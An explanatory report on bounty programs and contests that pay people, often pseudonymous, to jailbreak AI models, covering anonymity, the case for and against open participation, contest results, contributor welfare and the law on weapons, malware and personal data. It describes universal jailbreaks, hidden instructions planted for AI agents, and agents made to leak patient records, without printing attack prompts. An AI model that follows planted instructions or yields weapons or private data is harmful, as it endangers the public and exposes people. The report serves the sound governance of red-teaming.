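# Legal and ethical limits on paying anonymous people to elicit dangerous model outputs

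## Bounties for dangerous model outputs and what anonymity means in them

A bug bounty is a reward that an organization offers to anyone eligible who finds and reports a specified fault in a computer system. Software companies commonly use bounties to learn about security holes from people who might otherwise exploit them. AI companies now also offer bounties for getting a model to give answers its developer meant it to withhold, such as working malware, help with a biological weapon or a private person's data. An input that gets such an answer is called a jailbreak, and one that works across many forbidden questions is called a universal jailbreak.

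Paying for jailbreaks is a recent practice. In August 2024 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks of a safety system it had not yet released. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* mentions an earlier invitation-only program that paid for safety issues in its released models, so Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) slightly overstated the case in reporting that no technology company then had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs. In mid-2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared seven AI developers and listed only Anthropic as paying for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has since started paying for them and offers more.

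Someone who reports a jailbreak to a bounty program proves it by submitting the dangerous output, or at least a method that produces it, and can keep a copy of both. In an ordinary bounty program, a researcher can often prove that a website has a flaw without taking anything. The organizer of a jailbreak bounty therefore has more reason to care who the participants are, but some of the people who are good at this work use pseudonyms.

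### From announcement to payment

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, runs a standing bounty called the 0Day Investigative Network, or 0DIN. Its terms, last updated in October 2026, give enough detail to trace one finding through the process. Suppose someone with the handle Saltmarsh has found an input that makes a popular chatbot explain something it should refuse.

Saltmarsh first opens an account, giving an email address, a country and a first and last name. 0DIN recommends sending only a short abstract at this stage, describing the general nature of the flaw and naming the models it affects. Within three business days, 0DIN says whether the flaw is in scope and roughly what it might pay. If either side stops there, 0DIN never receives the dangerous text.

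If both want to continue, Saltmarsh sends the full details and 0DIN tries to validate them within two weeks, during which Saltmarsh must keep them confidential. When several people report the same low-severity flaw, the second gets half the bounty and the third gets a fifth. For more serious flaws, people who report within seven days of the first submission split the reward. Once they reach an agreement, 0DIN commits to paying Saltmarsh within 30 days, and Saltmarsh must then provide government photo identification and a US tax form. 0DIN contacts the company that makes the model only after the agreement, and the company can ask for the full report. 0DIN publishes an advisory when it judges that the jailbreak no longer materially affects mainstream models, and Saltmarsh decides whether to be named in it.

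In this example, Saltmarsh is the contributor and 0DIN is the organizer, the body that sets the rules and decides who wins. The developer is the company that made the model, and it has no part in the decision to pay. 0DIN's eligible models include those from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, so it regularly buys faults in systems that Mozilla does not own. In June 2026, after one jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 drew wide press attention, 0DIN published a post titled *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11*.

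Anthropic is both organizer and developer in its own bounties. A separate company, HackerOne, is the platform that hosts the bounty and manages contributors' accounts. OpenAI also organizes bounties on its own models.

The arrangement with the most parties is the Arena, a website where people compete for prizes by attacking AI models. Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh security company, runs the site and organizes the contests, while the developers appear as sponsors. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI put up $300,000 in prizes for a contest that opened in October 2026. Governments sometimes take part too. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute worked with Gray Swan and several developers on a paper that drew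 on data from one public competition.

The money may pass through yet another company. For a small contest at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2025, Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33* rules named Stripe, a payment processor, as the company that would handle prizes. Gray Swan paid contributors only once their total winnings passed $100, and carried smaller sums over to later contests. An automated grader scored each submission immediately, and contributors could appeal to human judges. Contributors to the Arena also have little control over who sees their work afterwards, because Gray Swan's general terms give the company "and its partners" an irrevocable license to use and share each submission for any purpose.

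### Current programs compared

OpenAI began its present program in April 2026 with a top reward of $25,000. In July, OpenAI (2026) raised that to $50,000 and made the program private and ongoing, with GPT-5.6 as the model under test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), the application page for the April round, describes the task most clearly. A contributor had to find one prompt that would get answers to all five of OpenAI's biosafety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation.

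Anthropic's most recent published bounty figure for universal jailbreaks dates from May 2025, when the company offered up to $25,000 for jailbreaks of an unreleased set of filters meant to block information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (Anthropic, 2025). Later that month it moved the participants to a successor program, also invitation-only, for its newer Claude Opus 4 model.

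| Program | Reward | How one gets in | What the contributor submits | What the contributor keeps secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Bio Bounty Program | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak; smaller awards for partial success at OpenAI's discretion | Application with name, affiliation and experience; existing ChatGPT account | A universal jailbreak that defeats OpenAI's set biosafety challenge | Non-disclosure agreement; in the April 2026 round it covered prompts, answers, findings and communications |
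| Anthropic universal-jailbreak bounty | Up to $25,000 (May 2025 terms) | Application for an invitation; HackerOne is the platform | A verified universal jailbreak on weapons topics | No rule in the public announcement; accepted contributors get detailed instructions |
| 0DIN | $500 to $15,000 | Open account; identity documents before payment | An original, unreported flaw in the latest generation of a widely used model | Details during validation and, after an agreement, until coordinated publication |
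| Gray Swan Arena | Varies by contest; $300,000 in total for the October 2026 contest | Open registration for adults, one account each, with some countries excluded | A successful attack, through the Arena's own interface | The jailbreak, until Gray Swan has awarded all prizes or, in some contests, for 30 days after the end |

These bounties pay for different things. The $15,000 at the top of 0DIN's range is for extracting a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. For an ordinary bypass of a model's safeguards, 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists $500 to $1,000, although its general terms allow for a higher severity rating. OpenAI pays much more, $50,000, because it asks for a single input that gets past the safeguards on a whole set of questions. That is still less than a third of the $172,000 it will pay for the worst conventional security holes. Pogorelec (2026) reported this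 new maximum for exceptional critical findings in November, in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*.

Developers mostly keep jailbreaks out of the bounties that anyone can enter. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems such as attacks that hijack an AI agent, but it excluded jailbreaks and said it handles certain types of harm in private campaigns. Anthropic's public security bounty has a similar exclusion, though it gives an email address for reporting jailbreaks. Around July 1, 2026, when the US government lifted export controls on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic made a partial exception by announcing a planned HackerOne program for cyber jailbreaks of that model (Quartz, 2026). The announcement doesn't mention a reward.

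Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that every model on the company's public Arena has its guardrails in place. The company also runs private arenas for developers, sometimes with unguarded models, and only vetted people who have signed non-disclosure agreements can take part in them. The October contest involved planting hidden instructions in simulated environments where an AI agent would come across them. A winning entry of that kind can be useful to a criminal without necessarily containing anything like a weapons recipe.

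Most people who enter these contests never receive any money. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that an eight-level challenge drew 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats, and that Anthropic paid a total of $55,000 to four teams. Only one of the four had passed every level with a clearly universal jailbreak. If an organizer asks for documents only from people it is about to pay, it learns nothing more about the rest, including anyone who found something and chose not to submit it. OpenAI requires an application before any testing, so its form covers everyone it admits.

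### Degrees of anonymity

"Anonymous" can mean different things, depending on who doesn't know the contributor's name. The mildest form is public anonymity, in which the payer knows who the contributor is but the public does not. 0DIN offers this form. Readers of the advisory see no name, or only "Saltmarsh", while 0DIN has a copy of a passport and a tax form. 0DIN states in its terms that "we must know who we are paying". Saltmarsh could have the same kind of anonymity in OpenAI's program, except that OpenAI would know the name before the first prompt.

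The Arena offers a looser form of anonymity. Saltmarsh would appear on a public leaderboard, and in the rules of its *Machine in the Middle* contest, Gray Swan told entrants to verify their accounts and update their contact information. Gray Swan also protects developers by hiding which company's model is behind a challenge. In *Proving Ground*, its weekly practice series, contributors who try to identify the model risk disqualification.

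A platform can also stand between the two sides, so that it knows who the contributor is and the organizer does not. For its public security bounty, Anthropic tells contributors to create their test accounts with an alias address from HackerOne and to attach their HackerOne handle to the requests they send. Its staff can read Saltmarsh's report, reproduce the fault and approve a reward while dealing only with a handle. HackerOne holds the account and whatever it has verified about the person behind it. This separation does not guarantee anonymity. Anthropic promises to protect contributors' names and contact details, which suggests that it sometimes receives them, and it makes an exception for disclosures that the law compels.

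Under full anonymity, nobody in the program knows the participant's legal identity, including whoever pays. JailbreakMe's *Quick Start*, the undated guide to a series of online tournaments, describes such an arrangement. Contestants sent messages to an AI agent that guarded a secret phrase, and the system automatically transferred the prize pool to the first one who extracted it. The guide describes no step where the winner gives a name. If Saltmarsh won, the operators would have a record of the messages and of where the money went. Somebody might later connect that record to a person, but the operators would have no passport copy to give a court or the police.

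The prize in that tournament was for a harmless phrase. JailbreakMe is evidence that an organizer can pay a complete stranger automatically, but not that anyone has bought weapons information this way. The guide also mentions plans to let companies set up their own tournaments. Among the four programs in the table, 0DIN and OpenAI plainly rule out full anonymity for the people they pay. The Arena's public rules are less explicit, but a winner must either be paid through Stripe or make other arrangements with Gray Swan's staff.

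### Unknown identity and unknown intent

An organizer can, at least in principle, verify a person's identity by checking a document, but this doesn't establish what that person intends to do with a jailbreak. People can therefore easily misread a missing name as a sign of bad purpose, or a verified name as reassurance.

When an applicant to OpenAI's program gives a real name, university post and record in biology, OpenAI knows whom to look for if something goes wrong. Applicants know this too, which probably deters some people. But the applicant could still submit one jailbreak and keep a second, and the experience that makes this person a useful tester would also make misuse more effective. Saltmarsh might hide a name for ordinary reasons, such as an employer that dislikes outside work or a wish to keep a hobby separate from a profession. Fredrikson told Kahn that the best performer on the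 original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne who happened to be good at tricking models. A program that asks applicants for their affiliation and experience could easily pass over someone like that, whatever their intentions.

Anthropic has argued that identity is relevant to purpose. In explaining which cybersecurity requests Fable 5 should block, it observes that attackers and professional testers do many of the same things, but differ in who they are and what authorization they have. It therefore expects to block the riskier requests until it can better limit access to "known good actors". This reasoning suits a security firm testing a client's network, where a contract names the tester and the target. It helps less with a bounty, because the organizer has already authorized everyone who accepts the rules, including anyone who entered to learn how to get past the safeguards. Authorization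 doesn't distinguish these entrants from the others, so the remaining question is who they are. To be "known good", an entrant needs a history of conduct as well as an identity, and that history can be attached to either a handle or a legal name.

Organizers rely on contributors' conduct. Anthropic's security bounty generally presumes good faith from people who follow its rules, which say, among other things, that contributors should exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it and should not demand payment as a condition of disclosing it. Anthropic can check some of this for a contributor it knows only as Saltmarsh by reading the report and the activity on the test account. It cannot see what Saltmarsh does with a copy at home, even if it has checked Saltmarsh's passport.

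## Whether to pay strangers for dangerous outputs at all

An organizer has to decide whether to pay contributors whose intentions are unknown. The law limits this choice, but a legal bounty could still do more harm than good. Whether it does depends in large part on how many faults paid strangers would report that nobody else would have reported in time, and on how much dangerous material and skill the bounty would add to what already exists.

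### Reasons to pay anyone who can find a fault

A developer that tests a model only with employees and invited experts learns how well it resists people like them, but criminals can attack it without passing any screening. Dane Sherrets of HackerOne made a version of this argument in HackerOne's account of Anthropic's 2025 jailbreak challenge, saying that internal teams concentrate on defending a system while outside researchers look for flaws that others might miss. HackerOne has a commercial interest in this view because it makes money by hosting bounties.

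Companies can also choose their invited testers badly. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) described a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees helped people get into the company's access programs, while applicants without connections might never hear back. The impression came from informal discussions among colleagues, and the programs have changed since. Still, an organizer that pays for results has less need to guess in advance who will be a good tester.

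Someone who has found a universal jailbreak can report it for free, publish it or sell it. A bounty adds a lawful way to earn money from it. The bounty may not have to match the highest private offer, because many people would take less to avoid dealing with criminals. Contest organizers don't report what private buyers would have paid, so nobody can tell from the published results how often this works. Some jailbreaks circulate for free. In May 2025 Anthropic began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks for biological threats that people had come across on social media and public forums.

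Anonymity can bring in people who would otherwise stay silent. Longpre and colleagues wrote that researchers feared lawsuits and account suspensions, and that companies had already suspended some accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. Longpre and colleagues worried that this would push researchers toward safer, less important problems. How much anonymity a person needs depends on the threat. Someone hiding a hobby from an employer only needs to be anonymous to the public, but someone who fears a government that could demand the organizer's records may need to be anonymous to the organizer too.

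### Reasons not to

An information hazard is a risk from spreading true information that somebody could use to do harm. A jailbreak bounty can produce dangerous answers and methods for getting more of them, and it can make participants better at finding such methods.

Contest organizers can add to the hazard by giving contributors feedback. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a public test in which an automated grader told contributors whether an answer had enough detail to count as harmful. Anthropic acknowledged that a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to learn how good they were. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes later bounties in which Anthropic raised the reward by 5 percent for each additional answer with at least three quarters of the detail that an unguarded model would give. Anthropic had good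 reason to reward detail, since a vague answer doesn't prove that a safeguard has failed, but this means that the organizer pays more for more dangerous text.

A jailbroken answer can also be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreaks on a test of graduate-level science questions unrelated to weapons. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74 percent right, but its score fell to 49 percent under one jailbreak and 32 percent under the other. An untrained person who obtained a weapons recipe this way might not notice the errors. The difference between the two jailbroken scores worried the researchers, who expected attackers to find methods that preserve more of a model's ability.

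A contributor can sell the same jailbreak twice. Secrecy terms deter this only if the organizer can identify the seller, and a fully anonymous seller risks little more than a pseudonym's reputation. A quick fix reduces what a second buyer would pay, but the method may still work on other companies' models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, tested whether attacks transfer between models, using attacks from a Gray Swan contest on planting hidden instructions for AI agents. They tried 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 on the other models, and between 44 and 81 percent succeeded, depending on the model. Weapons jailbreaks might transfer less well, but an organizer should not assume that one developer's fix has made a purchased method worthless.

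Rewards also attract people with little interest in the work. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) reported in October 2026 that large technology companies were receiving floods of poorly researched, AI-generated bug reports. The code-hosting site GitHub had by then split its bounty into a public and a private scheme after a similar flood, according to *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026). The bug reports concerned conventional software, and they wasted reviewers' time but did not give anyone a weapon.

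Anthropic seems to have had a related problem in its jailbreak bounties. When Cunningham and colleagues counted attempts, they left out users who had 5 percent or less of their requests refused by the filters, because those users might not have been testing. Anthropic also replaced general usage credits with free access to one specified model, partly to prevent misuse. These measures are suited to stopping people who want free use of an expensive model, but someone collecting weapons information would set off the filters constantly and look like a hardworking contributor.

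The people whom a weapon or a fraud would hurt have no say in whether an organizer pays strangers for dangerous outputs. The organizer can reply that these people did not agree to the release of a faulty model either, and that leaving the fault for criminals to find could be worse. That reply is convincing when the developer can repair the fault, but much weaker when the model's weights are already public, because nobody can update every downloaded copy. 0DIN and other organizers that buy reports of faults in models they don't own also depend on the developer to act on those reports.

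### Evidence from large contests

Anthropic's public test, the eight-level challenge mentioned earlier, ran from February 3 to 10, 2025. Anyone could try to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer questions about chemical weapons despite filters that checked both the user's request and the model's answer. Two days in, Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 for the first person to get through all eight questions and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

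Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic added $25,000 to the announced prizes to pay all four. The reported total of 339 participants matches the number who passed the first question, so it may leave out people who tried but didn't pass it.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a much larger contest, which Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Contributors attacked 22 models in 44 invented situations, in which each model acted as an agent with simulated tools. In one, the agent was a medical clerk with access to the records of 100 fictional patients, and contributors tried to make it reveal another patient's information. An automated judge ruled first, and experts from the UK institute could hear appeals. Gray Swan (2025) announced that the institute's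 US counterpart had joined as a co-judge for the final wave. Attacks succeeded repeatedly against every model on every kind of task.

| Contest | Participants | Effort | Successes | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier invited bounty, on a prototype of the filters | 183 active | More than 3,000 hours over two months | No jailbreak that worked on all ten questions | Up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak |
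| Anthropic's public test | 339 | More than 300,000 chats; about 3,700 hours | Four participants passed all eight questions, one with a clearly universal jailbreak | $55,000 |
| Gray Swan and UK AI Security Institute agent challenge | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million attempts | More than 62,000 | $171,800 |
| Gray Swan's later contest on hidden instructions | 464 | About 272,000 attempts | 8,648 | $40,000 |

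The successes in the table are not equivalent. In the agent contests, a single forbidden action counted as a success, and a contributor could earn another by using much the same trick on a different model. The agent challenge cost less than $3 in prize money per success, but most of those successes were probably not separate faults. In the later contest, Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of nearly identical attacks that worked across several tasks and models, and four of the families each came from a single person.

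Anthropic changed the filters between the tests in the first two rows, so the results don't show that the public found what the invited testers had missed. The prototype refused so many harmless questions that it might not have been practical to use, and the later version was more permissive. The invited testers also had to get answers to ten questions instead of eight.

None of these contests included a comparison group of vetted testers who attacked the same system with the same time, tools and pay. The closest comparison involves a later version of Anthropic's filters. Bounty participants sent it about 569,000 queries without finding a jailbreak that got detailed answers to every question. Cunningham and colleagues note that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. This suggests that expertise and tools can matter more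 than the number of testers. The comparison isn't fair, though, because nobody matched the two groups' hours or equipment, and Anthropic had selected its bounty participants too.

The bounties helped Anthropic improve its defenses. Against an older version of the filters, participants found 13 serious faults in 695,000 queries. A fault counted as serious if it let them get detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. Anthropic redesigned the filters to address weaknesses that testing had exposed, and participants found one serious fault in about 198,000 attempts against the final version. The programs were invitation-only, so they are better evidence for paying outsiders than for paying complete strangers.

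The contest organizers report no case in which a participant used a finding to hurt someone. This is mildly reassuring, especially given how many people took part, but organizers would rarely learn of such a case, since a contributor could use a jailbreak months later under another account. The success rates are also a poor guide to ordinary attacks. Anthropic left its filters unchanged during the public test, whereas in normal use it could update them and investigate suspicious users. In the contest on hidden instructions, contributors could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger.

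Gray Swan and its partners restricted access to the attacks they collected in that contest. They gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, and gave the full set to the UK and US government institutes. They published only 95 attacks, all against the open-weight model Qwen and none effective on the closed models they tested. This limits what readers of the research can misuse, although contestants still have the attacks they wrote.

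### What organizers owe contributors

Anthropic split the prize money from its public test among four winners. If it had spread the money over all the hours that people spent on the test, everyone would have earned about $15 an hour. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), researchers in South Korea, paid everyone about that rate in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, giving each of 20 participants $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, whatever the participant found.

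Contest terms can make the odds worse for individuals. In its April 2026 round, OpenAI promised the full reward only to the first person with a true universal jailbreak, so someone who independently solved the same problem a day later was promised nothing. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) recommended paying testers for their time instead of by quota, because quotas add to the stress of seeing harmful content. An open contest can't easily do this because it would have to trust strangers to report their own hours. But it can set fixed payments for partial results and publish how many people entered earlier rounds and how many won anything, so that new contributors know their chances.

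Some of the work is also distressing. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from content moderation, in which people mostly review material that others have made. A tester has to imagine what a malicious person wants, act that out with the model and document the result. The paper cites accounts of guilt, nightmares and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Content workers in the research for *AURA* (2024) could feel worse about themselves the better they were at getting harmful output. In *Organization Matters* (2025), testers complained that their institutions did not acknowledge the psychological toll.

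*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) pointed out that there isn't much research on how common these effects are. People who reviewed conversations for Anthropic's 2022 study generally enjoyed the task. In a study by Kim and colleagues, graduates of regional universities tried to make models repeat stereotypes about people like themselves. The participants reported stress and negative thoughts about their group, but also a sense of agency from protecting others. Bounty contributors may cope better than employees because they can stop whenever they like, although a prize gives them a reason to continue when they would rather stop. Technical questions about chemistry probably upset fewer people than sexual or racist material.

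Kim and colleagues warned applicants about offensive content in the recruitment notice and screened them with a trauma questionnaire. They turned away seven people who showed certain symptoms and told them where to find counseling. An organizer could offer Saltmarsh much of this without learning a legal name. The organizer could describe the material in advance, let contributors skip topics and give them contact details for support.

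Secrecy agreements protect the public by keeping working jailbreaks out of circulation, but they can also isolate contributors and deny them credit. Pendse and colleagues describe how content moderators bound by such agreements rarely get recognition for their work, and note that some AI testers face similar restrictions. An agreement narrower than OpenAI's could keep the method and the dangerous answer secret but let contributors say they took part, talk to a doctor about the work and, after a reasonable time, say whether the developer has fixed the problem.

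An organizer may exclude contributors from certain countries, sometimes because sanctions law requires it, and document checks can exclude still more people. Excluding people by country treats them as risks because of a government's conduct, and the organizer may lose reports from people who know languages and local threats that its own staff do not. It should at least state the exclusions before anyone starts, because if it accepts a finding and only then says it cannot pay, it has obtained the work for free.

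### Personal data and weapons information

The more dangerous a fault is, the more important it is to fix and the more harmful it is to reveal, so severity alone doesn't determine whether to pay strangers to look for it. The decision also depends on who gets hurt, whether the organizer can undo the damage, and whether contributors can demonstrate the fault without producing a dangerous output.

If a bounty pays people to make a chatbot reveal private information, and the chatbot discloses a real person's medical history, that person loses their privacy as soon as a contributor reads it, however honest the contributor is. Organizers can usually avoid this by using invented records, as Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute did. An open bounty is then easy to defend, as long as contributors keep successful methods secret until the developer has had time to respond. Tests with invented records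 cannot detect whether a model memorized real people's data during training. To test for that, an organizer could limit contributors to seeking their own information or that of volunteers who have agreed to the test.

Instructions for a biological weapon could harm a very large number of people who can't be asked for permission, though someone would first have to act on them and would also need materials and skill. A developer can repair a filter after a report, but it can't take back accurate instructions that a contributor has copied. Even a small chance that a bounty puts those instructions in the wrong hands is therefore a strong reason to limit who takes part, especially if a smaller group could find most of the same faults.

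The evidence that a few people produce many of the best attacks makes such a limit more practical. An organizer can run an open contest with harmless targets, such as a secret phrase or a fictional patient's file, then invite the strongest contributors to work on the dangerous questions. Anthropic started its May 2025 weapons bounty with people from its earlier program, and OpenAI invited biology testers it already trusted. Skill at extracting a secret phrase may not carry over completely to biology, and a good contest record doesn't prove good intentions. But this approach lets unknown people take part without giving them weapons questions at the start.

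Anthropic's public test is the main counterexample, since it let anyone attempt questions about chemical weapons. The hazard was probably lower then. Three months later, Anthropic still wrote that only some future models might need its stricter weapons protections, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic made the May bounty invitation-only, although it said this was to respond quickly to submissions. For a current model, an organizer would need a much better reason to open the same questions to everyone, such as evidence that vetted testers were missing serious faults that strangers could find.

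## Which outputs are unlawful to obtain, keep or share

An organizer that pays for dangerous outputs has to make sure that contributors can lawfully produce them. Suppose a contributor, Saltmarsh, gets a chatbot to explain how to make a bomb, saves the answer and submits it to a bounty program. In the United States, this is usually legal unless Saltmarsh wants to help with a violent crime or knows that the recipient is planning one. In the United Kingdom, just reading the answer online can be an offense unless Saltmarsh has a reasonable excuse.

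Laws on dangerous content vary in whether they restrict asking for it, possessing it or passing it on, in what a person must know or intend, and in how they treat research. An organizer can promise not to sue Saltmarsh, but it cannot give anyone permission to commit a crime. In 2022 the US Justice Department advised prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers, and Longpre and colleagues extended its definition of good faith to research on AI. The department's policy is little help here because it concerns unauthorized access to computers, not the content someone gets from them.

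### Weapons instructions

The main US law on weapons instructions is section 842(p) of title 18 of the US Code. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), the section makes it a crime to teach people how to build or use explosives, bombs or weapons of mass destruction, or to pass on instructions for doing so, while intending that someone use the information for a federal crime of violence or knowing that the recipient intends to. The section does not prohibit asking for instructions or keeping them.

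Saltmarsh distributes the bomb instructions by submitting them. In an abridged report, the Congressional Research Service noted that courts had read "distribution" in other laws to include email, and that a court might extend the section to advice on getting ingredients or escaping afterwards. But Saltmarsh has no criminal purpose, and the organizer wants the instructions so that someone can fix the model.

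The organizer faces more legal risk if it runs the model, because it is then giving weapons instructions to a stranger. As long as it knows nothing about Saltmarsh's plans, it lacks the knowledge that the law requires. It could lose that protection if Saltmarsh described a planned attack in the chat and an employee read it. Contributors often pose as malicious users, so the rules should prohibit mentioning real targets, and staff need a procedure for handling messages that seem serious.

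The US biological weapons statute, section 175 of the same title, restricts physical things. Knowingly developing, acquiring or possessing a biological agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon is a crime. Possessing one is a lesser crime if genuine research or another peaceful purpose does not reasonably justify its type or quantity. A written answer is not a biological agent, but a contributor who tested the answer in a laboratory could break this law. The federal chemical weapons statute also concerns materials and equipment. Bounty rules should therefore forbid physical tests of weapons instructions, even though this leaves the organizer less certain that an answer would work.

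Section 58 of the UK's *Terrorism Act 2000* covers information of a kind that would probably help someone commit or prepare an act of terrorism. A person can commit the offense by collecting or recording such information, possessing a document that contains it or, since 2019, viewing such a document online. The maximum sentence is 15 years. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the person sympathized with terrorism. The House of Lords narrowed the offense in *R v G and R v J* (2009), holding that the information must by its nature call for an explanation, which excludes ordinary reference works.

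Saltmarsh would have to rely on the defense of reasonable excuse. The Act gives academic research and journalism as examples but allows others. A university researcher with an approved project would probably find the defense easier to use than a hobbyist trying to win a prize. Once a defendant produces enough evidence of an excuse, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. An organizer can help by giving contributors dated instructions that explain the purpose of the test and limit what they may ask. The instructions should also require contributors to delete the answers, because the excuse weakens once the organizer no longer needs the answers.

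EU law is closer to the American approach. The 2017 directive on combating terrorism requires member states to punish people who give or receive instruction in making weapons for a terrorist purpose, but individual countries can go further.

### Export controls and nuclear secrets

US export controls apply to some technical information as well as to goods. The Export Administration Regulations cover technology for producing many dangerous pathogens and chemicals, and the International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover technical data about military weapons. Under both, showing such information to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Permanent residents and people with refugee status are generally not foreign nationals for this purpose.

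If Saltmarsh is a Brazilian student in Boston and a model outputs controlled details of a production process to them, whoever runs the model may have exported those details to Brazil. Whether a license is needed can depend on Saltmarsh's nationality, which an organizer cannot tell from a handle. The arms regulations are stricter because they consider every citizenship a person has ever held. The government can impose civil penalties on an exporter that did not know it was breaking the rules (strict liability), but a criminal conviction requires proof that the violation was willful.

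Both sets of rules exclude information that is already public. This exclusion probably covers most of what a chatbot repeats from textbooks and papers. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers an answer that combines public facts into an unpublished method or corrects a mistake in a published one.

The export rules also exempt fundamental research, meaning research that scientists ordinarily publish and for which they have accepted no secrecy restrictions. Confidentiality agreements make this exemption harder to use for a bounty. For example, OpenAI required contributors to its April 2026 biology bounty to keep all prompts and answers secret. Such an agreement makes no difference to facts that were public before the test.

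Under the Atomic Energy Act, data on the design or manufacture of nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data" unless the government has declassified it or removed it from the category. The US government has maintained that this applies even to information that private people work out for themselves. In 1979 it persuaded a court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb that the journalist Howard Morland had put together without access to classified documents. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, so the appeals court never ruled on the question. The same question would arise if a chatbot assembled a weapon design from open literature.

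The Atomic Energy Act makes it a serious crime to disclose Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or with reason to believe that someone will use the data that way. Acquiring the data with such an intent is also a crime. The Act has no general exception for private safety research. An organizer that showed a credible bomb design to unidentified people around the world would struggle to argue that it had no reason to expect foreign use. A public bounty should exclude nuclear weapons design and let the Department of Energy arrange any tests with people it has cleared.

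### Malware

US federal law does not generally prohibit writing or possessing malware. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law on hacking, makes it a crime to knowingly transmit code and thereby intentionally damage a computer without authorization. It would usually be legal for Saltmarsh to get ransomware from a chatbot, examine it on a spare computer and send it to the organizer as a clearly labeled sample. Running it against a company's server to show that it works would be a crime, even if done for the bounty.

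Possessing some outputs can be unlawful. Federal wiretap law prohibits making, possessing or selling a device that the person knows, or has reason to know, is primarily useful for secretly intercepting communications and has crossed or will cross state lines. Prosecutors have applied this law to software, including the phone-monitoring app StealthGenie in 2014. Some states have their own rules. For example, Maryland prohibits possessing ransomware with intent to use it on someone's computer without authorization, but exempts research.

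Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers more of the steps that come before an attack. It is an offense to make, adapt, supply or obtain a program or other electronic data intending that someone use it for a computer crime, or to supply it believing that someone is likely to do so. The maximum sentence is two years. Liability depends on what the person intended or believed, so being a researcher is relevant mainly as evidence of that. The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems also requires criminal intent for offenses involving hacking tools.

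A contributor who sends ransomware only to the organizer would rarely believe the organizer was likely to use it for a crime, but one who posts the code on an open forum and sends the organizer a link would be in a much weaker legal position. The same could be true of a jailbreak prompt written to produce malware, because the UK definition includes electronic data as well as finished programs.

Since 2022 the US Commerce Department has applied export controls to tools for generating, delivering or operating "intrusion software", and to the technology for developing it. Intrusion software is roughly software that gets around a computer's defenses to take data or run outside commands. These particular controls do not cover intrusion software itself, or technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure, which means reporting a flaw to, or analyzing it with, those responsible for fixing it or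 coordinating the repair.

A report to a developer about a jailbreak of its model seems to fit this exclusion. It fits less well if the model's answer contains a working attack on another company's product, because the model's developer cannot repair that product. The exclusion covers technology but not finished tools for delivering attacks. A separate license exception permits many exports of cybersecurity tools, but not to every country or customer, and not when the exporter has reason to expect unauthorized use. A contributor should therefore send no more code than the organizer needs to understand the fault.

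### Real people's data

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts most duties on the controller, the person or organization that decides why and how to use personal data. UK law is largely the same. The GDPR applies to American companies that handle personal data in the course of the activities of their EU establishments, and to many others that offer services to people in the EU.

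An organizer who leaves the extraction to strangers is probably still a controller. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that the Jehovah's Witnesses community was a joint controller, with its members, of the notes they took about people they visited at home. The community organized and encouraged the visits, and the court held that this was enough even if it never saw the notes. A bounty organizer sets the goal and pays for results, so the argument for joint responsibility seems at least as strong.

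Saltmarsh would probably be a controller too. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities, but extracting a patient's diagnosis for a reward is unlikely to qualify. Joint controllers must agree on who does what, such as who answers requests for copies of personal data, and an organizer would find that agreement hard to enforce against someone whose name it doesn't know. An organizer could try to make contributors its processors, who handle data only on its instructions, but this requires a binding contract and doesn't suit people who choose their own methods.

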